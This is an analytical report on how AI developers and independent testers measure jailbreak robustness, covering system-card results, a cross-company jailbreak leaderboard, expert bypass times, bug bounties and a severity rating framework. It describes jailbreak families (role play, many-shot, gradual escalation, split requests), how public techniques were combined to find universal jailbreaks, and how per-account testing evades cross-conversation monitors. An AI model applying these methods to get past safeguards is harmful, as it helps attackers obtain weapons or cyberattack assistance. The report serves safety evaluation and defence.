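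The plan is still worth carrying out, because a defence that fails against a known family will fail in use, and one that works only on the families it was trained on is unlikely to stop new ones. But Nasr and colleagues point out that an evaluation can't prove a defence robust, only fail to prove it broken. A defender can therefore claim only that particular attackers, with a stated budget and stated knowledge, didn't get through.

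A defender can also test what happens after an unfamiliar attack succeeds, since some of the remaining risk depends on it. Testers could use a method the security team hasn't seen and measure how long the team takes to notice it, how much harmful content gets out in the meantime, and whether the fix also stops variations of the attack. They should then add the method to the test set and find another one for the next exercise.

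## What do developers and outside testers measure today?

Most of the results that developers and outside testers publish describe how well a model or product resists attack overall, not which of the four methods works against it. Some testers now also measure things that a success rate doesn't show, such as how long a jailbreak takes to find, how much the search costs and how much damage the jailbreak allows.

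### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Developers publish system cards with new models, describing the models' capabilities, risks and safety tests. Anthropic's September 2026 card separates single-turn tests from multi-turn ones. Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests. Anthropic reported in July that Claude Opus 5 maintained high rates of harmless answers in single-turn tests and behaved much like Opus 4.8 in multi-turn ones. On a new multi-turn test about elections, Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline answers than Opus 4.8.

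Splitting results by the number of turns doesn't separate the four methods. A many-shot prompt, a role-play prompt and a plain harmful request can each fit in one message, so a worse single-turn score may have nothing to do with jailbreaks. A multi-turn test could involve escalation, repeated questions or a divided request.

Anthropic also tests its models with and without the claude.ai system prompt. The safety instructions in that prompt improved Opus 5's handling of harmful requests in both kinds of test, so a company that builds its own product on the API might not get the protection that claude.ai users have.

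OpenAI reports refusal rates for one area, cybersecurity. On its own set of jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share not refused fell by a factor of nearly five. That is a large improvement, but the comparison is biased against Sol if the set includes jailbreaks that testers originally found on that model. The refusal rates also don't show how useful the remaining answers would be to an attacker. If the tests covered the model alone, the full product, with its classifiers, may block more.

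OpenAI's system card describes Astra as much more robust than Sol, including over longer trajectories. These could be long conversations or long agentic tasks, and neither is quite the same as gradual escalation. OpenAI says it bases the claim on offline tests and on jailbreak testing by its own staff and outsiders. The company reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that they still fail, and uses automated attackers to look for new ones.

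Two of OpenAI's other changes make outside testing harder. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. A tester who sends thousands of attacks from one account may get that account flagged, and would then be measuring a more cautious model than most users get. OpenAI also improved its safeguards' ability to use context from several conversations, which a monitor needs to catch a request divided among them. A tester who runs every attack in a fresh account wouldn't see the effect of this improvement.

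Anthropic has reported that its classifiers cut the overall success rate of jailbreak attacks from 86% to 4.4% in a test with 10,000 prompts, according to Kumari's article *Explained* in Business Standard. But if one method made up 5% of the prompts and the classifiers stopped everything else, that method would still have worked 88% of the time.

### The same attacks on several companies' models

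*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that AI companies have described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a model with its previous version. A reader can see that Astra improved on Sol, but not whether Astra is safer than a model from Google or xAI.

*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes how the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four models. The team collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and built software to combine them. It ran 1,000 randomly chosen combinations and 500 assembled with expert guidance against each model. The harmful requests concerned cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the requests in one of these domains.

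| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided attacks | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The gap between the two pairs of models is far too wide to be chance. But FAR.AI's announcement overstates the result by saying that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "did not fail once". Under its definition, an attack that worked on 70% of the requests in a domain would not count, so a model could score zero and still have answered many harmful requests. The search was also random, so even with no successes in 1,000 attacks, up to about 0.3% of such combinations could still be universal jailbreaks, at 95% confidence.

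The $14,200 cost is a lower limit because the search ended without finding anything. It is about 245 times the cost for Grok but only about 51 times the cost for Gemini, so the "hundredfold gap" is between the highest and lowest costs.

FAR.AI calls its test a floor because it used only basic, public techniques. The test also covered only the areas where developers have invested most. Cisco's multi-turn attacks on earlier Claude and GPT models covered a much wider range of topics and sometimes succeeded. Both results could easily be true of the same model.

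*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested two models, Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on a broader set of 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The researchers used four families of automated jailbreak, which are algorithms that an attacking model follows and don't necessarily match the four methods compared here. After hundreds of thousands of attempts, they had every apparent success judged again, which matters because at this scale even rare judging errors could outnumber the real successes.

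The industry consortium MLCommons (2026) aims for wider coverage of attacks, and in planning its jailbreak benchmark it gave priority to attacks from every branch of its taxonomy, down to individual mechanisms. The version Maple and colleagues describe has results for eleven attacks, so at least six of the taxonomy's 17 mechanisms have no results yet.

MLCommons also reports that none of 39 models scored as well under attack as in its ordinary safety test, and calls the drop in score the resilience gap. In a smaller test by Maple and colleagues, three models scored better under attack. The results may differ partly because the MLCommons test used images. A small gap is a good result only if the model also scored well in the ordinary test.

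A newer tracker from the AI safety company Gray Swan covers 17 benchmarks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the tracker found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. This is consistent with both gradual escalation and simple repetition, which call for different defenses. The tracker's prompt-injection results specify a limit of 15 attacks, within which hidden instructions compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Google did well here and poorly in FAR.AI's test, but the two results involve different models and attacks, so neither predicts the other.

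### How long an expert needs

The UK government's AI Security Institute times how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. The experts can combine methods and change tactics as they learn, so this test simulates a determined attacker more closely than any fixed list of attacks does.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to bypass the safeguards of two models released six months apart. The UK government describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. Every system the institute had tested remained vulnerable to some kind of bypass. This doesn't contradict FAR.AI's failure to break Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because the report predates both models.

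The increase applies only to certain categories of malicious request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker says that companies have made their models more robust against some kinds of misuse, but that other requests still take testers about ten minutes. A model can therefore look very strong in its system card while users post offensive output from it within days. The time testers needed also varied between providers, from about 30 minutes to about five hours.

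Some of the variation in such times is luck. Suppose that two models are equally hard to break, that an expert has the same chance of success in every minute of work, and that testers time one search on each. The chance that the second search takes at least $r$ times as long as the first is

$$\frac{1}{1+r}$$

The probability of a 40-fold difference arising by luck alone is about 2.4%, so luck is an unlikely explanation. For a tenfold difference, such as 30 minutes versus five hours, the probability is about 9%. Real experts also get better with practice, which would make the second model look weaker than it is. Timing several people on each model, and varying the order in which they test the models, would address both problems.

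Expert time measures the work of finding a universal jailbreak once. If the finder publishes it, other attackers can use it without repeating that work. Defenders also can't tell from the time which method succeeded or how close the others came. To show that, testers would need to log each approach they tried and when they gave it up.

### Bounties and other reports from outside

Companies also invite outsiders to look for jailbreaks. Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can report potential cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. The bounty programme 0DIN says it receives hundreds of vulnerabilities each month, which it rates with its own scoring system. The AI Security Institute reports that its biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks.

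Counts of bounty reports show that people keep finding weaknesses, but they can't show whether models are becoming safer. People usually don't report failed attempts, so the success rate can't be calculated. A higher count could mean weaker safeguards, more participants or bigger payments. Bounty hunters also have little reason to try methods they expect to fail, so a lack of many-shot reports wouldn't show that a model resists many-shot jailbreaking.

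The institute and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre welcomed the OpenAI and Anthropic bounty programmes in September 2025, but warned that handling reports can take a lot of work and that a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They advised companies to define the scope clearly, deal with known weaknesses first and make reports easy to reproduce. They left open how to judge the severity of a bypass when nobody knows where the model will be used.

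In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Barton-Cooper and FAR.AI's chief executive, Gleave, argue that researchers still have no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks, although companies can usually fix the ones they know about. Reporting programmes exist, but their scope can be narrow. Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 covers cybersecurity, so someone who found a persona that makes the model write propaganda would have to report it elsewhere.

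### Severity

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has proposed a common way to rate successful jailbreaks. Its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which the press covered in November 2026, concerns only cybersecurity safeguards. Kumari reports that the Forum will accept comments on version 1.0 until December 21. The Forum advises against relying on the framework before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

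A reviewer gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3. The first two measure how serious the jailbreak is, and the other two measure how likely people are to find and use it.

| Score | What 0 means | What 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models or tools already offer | Roughly the attack ability of a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and doesn't adapt to others | Works unchanged for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
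| Ease of deployment | Needs a skilled person to steer it | Lets a novice automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs very heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical, and capability gain influences it most. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new has no significance on this scale, however easy it is to use. The Forum adds that a jailbreak with a zero may still be harmful, but is a matter for ordinary security practice and the platform's own policies.

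Anthropic had published a very similar draft in July. It adds up four scores to give a level from 0 to 4, with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the result, for instance when no quick fix exists or when combining the jailbreak with another makes it more dangerous, but they can't lower it. Tom's Hardware notes the resemblance but couldn't confirm whether Anthropic helped write the Forum's version.

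Anthropic's draft uses the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been severe, because the example assumes that no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak today would score zero for capability gain, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell. The attack success rate would be the same in both cases, because the model would behave the same way.

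A jailbreak's success rate can also be a poor guide to its severity because Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests. Fable 5's classifiers leave a wide safety margin, so they stop many requests that Anthropic would rather allow if it could be sure they were harmless. A jailbreak that gets only those requests through might have a high success rate and do almost no damage. An attack that works on only one request in 20 could still be critical if that request produces a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw.

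Reliability still has some effect on severity. In Anthropic's draft, a technique that produces many wrong results scores lower for capability gain, because the attacker needs expert knowledge to pick out the right ones.

The four methods would probably score differently even if their success rates were equal. Anyone can copy a role-play or many-shot prompt that works, whereas escalating by hand means writing each message in response to the last. Software that automates the escalation removes most of that difference. Dividing a request takes some skill, and the result may apply to only one task, which would lower its score for scope. Reviewers also need to decide whether they are rating a method or a specific conversation. Crescendo is public, so the method rates high for ease of discovery, but a conversation that beats a particular safeguard may be very hard to find.

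When testers rate a jailbreak's severity against existing tools, one company's ratings depend partly on other companies' safeguards. If attackers can easily jailbreak one capable model, jailbreaking a better-defended model of similar ability adds less to what they can already do, so that jailbreak gets a lower severity rating. A company could then report fewer critical jailbreaks just because a competitor's safeguards were poor. Each rating should therefore state its date and the tools used for comparison.

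Severity ratings already appear in safety claims. Anthropic says in its September card that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This is reassuring about the worst cases, but there could still be any number of less severe jailbreaks, and the finding doesn't measure how often attacks on other subjects succeed.

### Tests that outsiders can't see

The US government has kept its tests secret. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported in July that federal agencies had until August 1 to set up a classified process for assessing frontier models. The White House discussed a framework for cybersecurity risks with OpenAI and Anthropic but doesn't plan to publish the details, according to Semafor's *View*. The White House is asking companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release.

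AI safety advocates object to testing models in secret, since medicines aren't approved that way and cars aren't tested that way. Semafor's columnist replies that the field is too young to certify any model as safe, and that the main purpose of testing is to give the government early knowledge of offensive capabilities, which it would want to keep private. That is a fair reason to hide what the models can do, but a weaker one for hiding how testers examine their safeguards, because a list of methods, budgets and judges would give attackers little help.

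Publishing a jailbreak prompt makes it more dangerous. In Anthropic's draft, a technique scores zero for discoverability if it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and it gets the full score if it is public. But when prompts are kept private, outsiders can't check whether a developer tested the longest prompts its model accepts, or whether one method caused most of the failures. Trusted outside reviewers could check the private prompts, as they can for the MLCommons benchmark, and the developer could publish the results for each method.

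### What a comparison of methods would need

None of these measures replaces testing all four methods on the same requests, but several testers could come much closer to that comparison by recording or publishing a little more information.

| Current measure | Useful addition |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's single-turn and multi-turn tests | A label for the method in each test, and very long prompts with harmless text as a control |
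| OpenAI's refusal rate on cybersecurity jailbreaks | Separate rates by method, with the number of attempts and the judge |
| The AI Security Institute's expert time | A log of the methods that failed as well as the one that worked |
| FAR.AI's universal jailbreaks | The effect of each technique on the chance of success |
| Bounty reports | The number of unsuccessful attempts, at least from a sample of participants |
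| The Forum's severity rating | Success rates, and harms outside cybersecurity |

FAR.AI may already have the data to compare families of techniques, because it assembled 1,000 attacks on each model at random. Suppose half of the attacks included role play and accounted for 45 of the 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5. Role play would then have raised the success rate from 3.6% to 9%, and other differences between the two groups would be unlikely to explain the increase. The 18 successes on Gemini are too few to compare more than 60 techniques, but they might be enough to compare four broad families.
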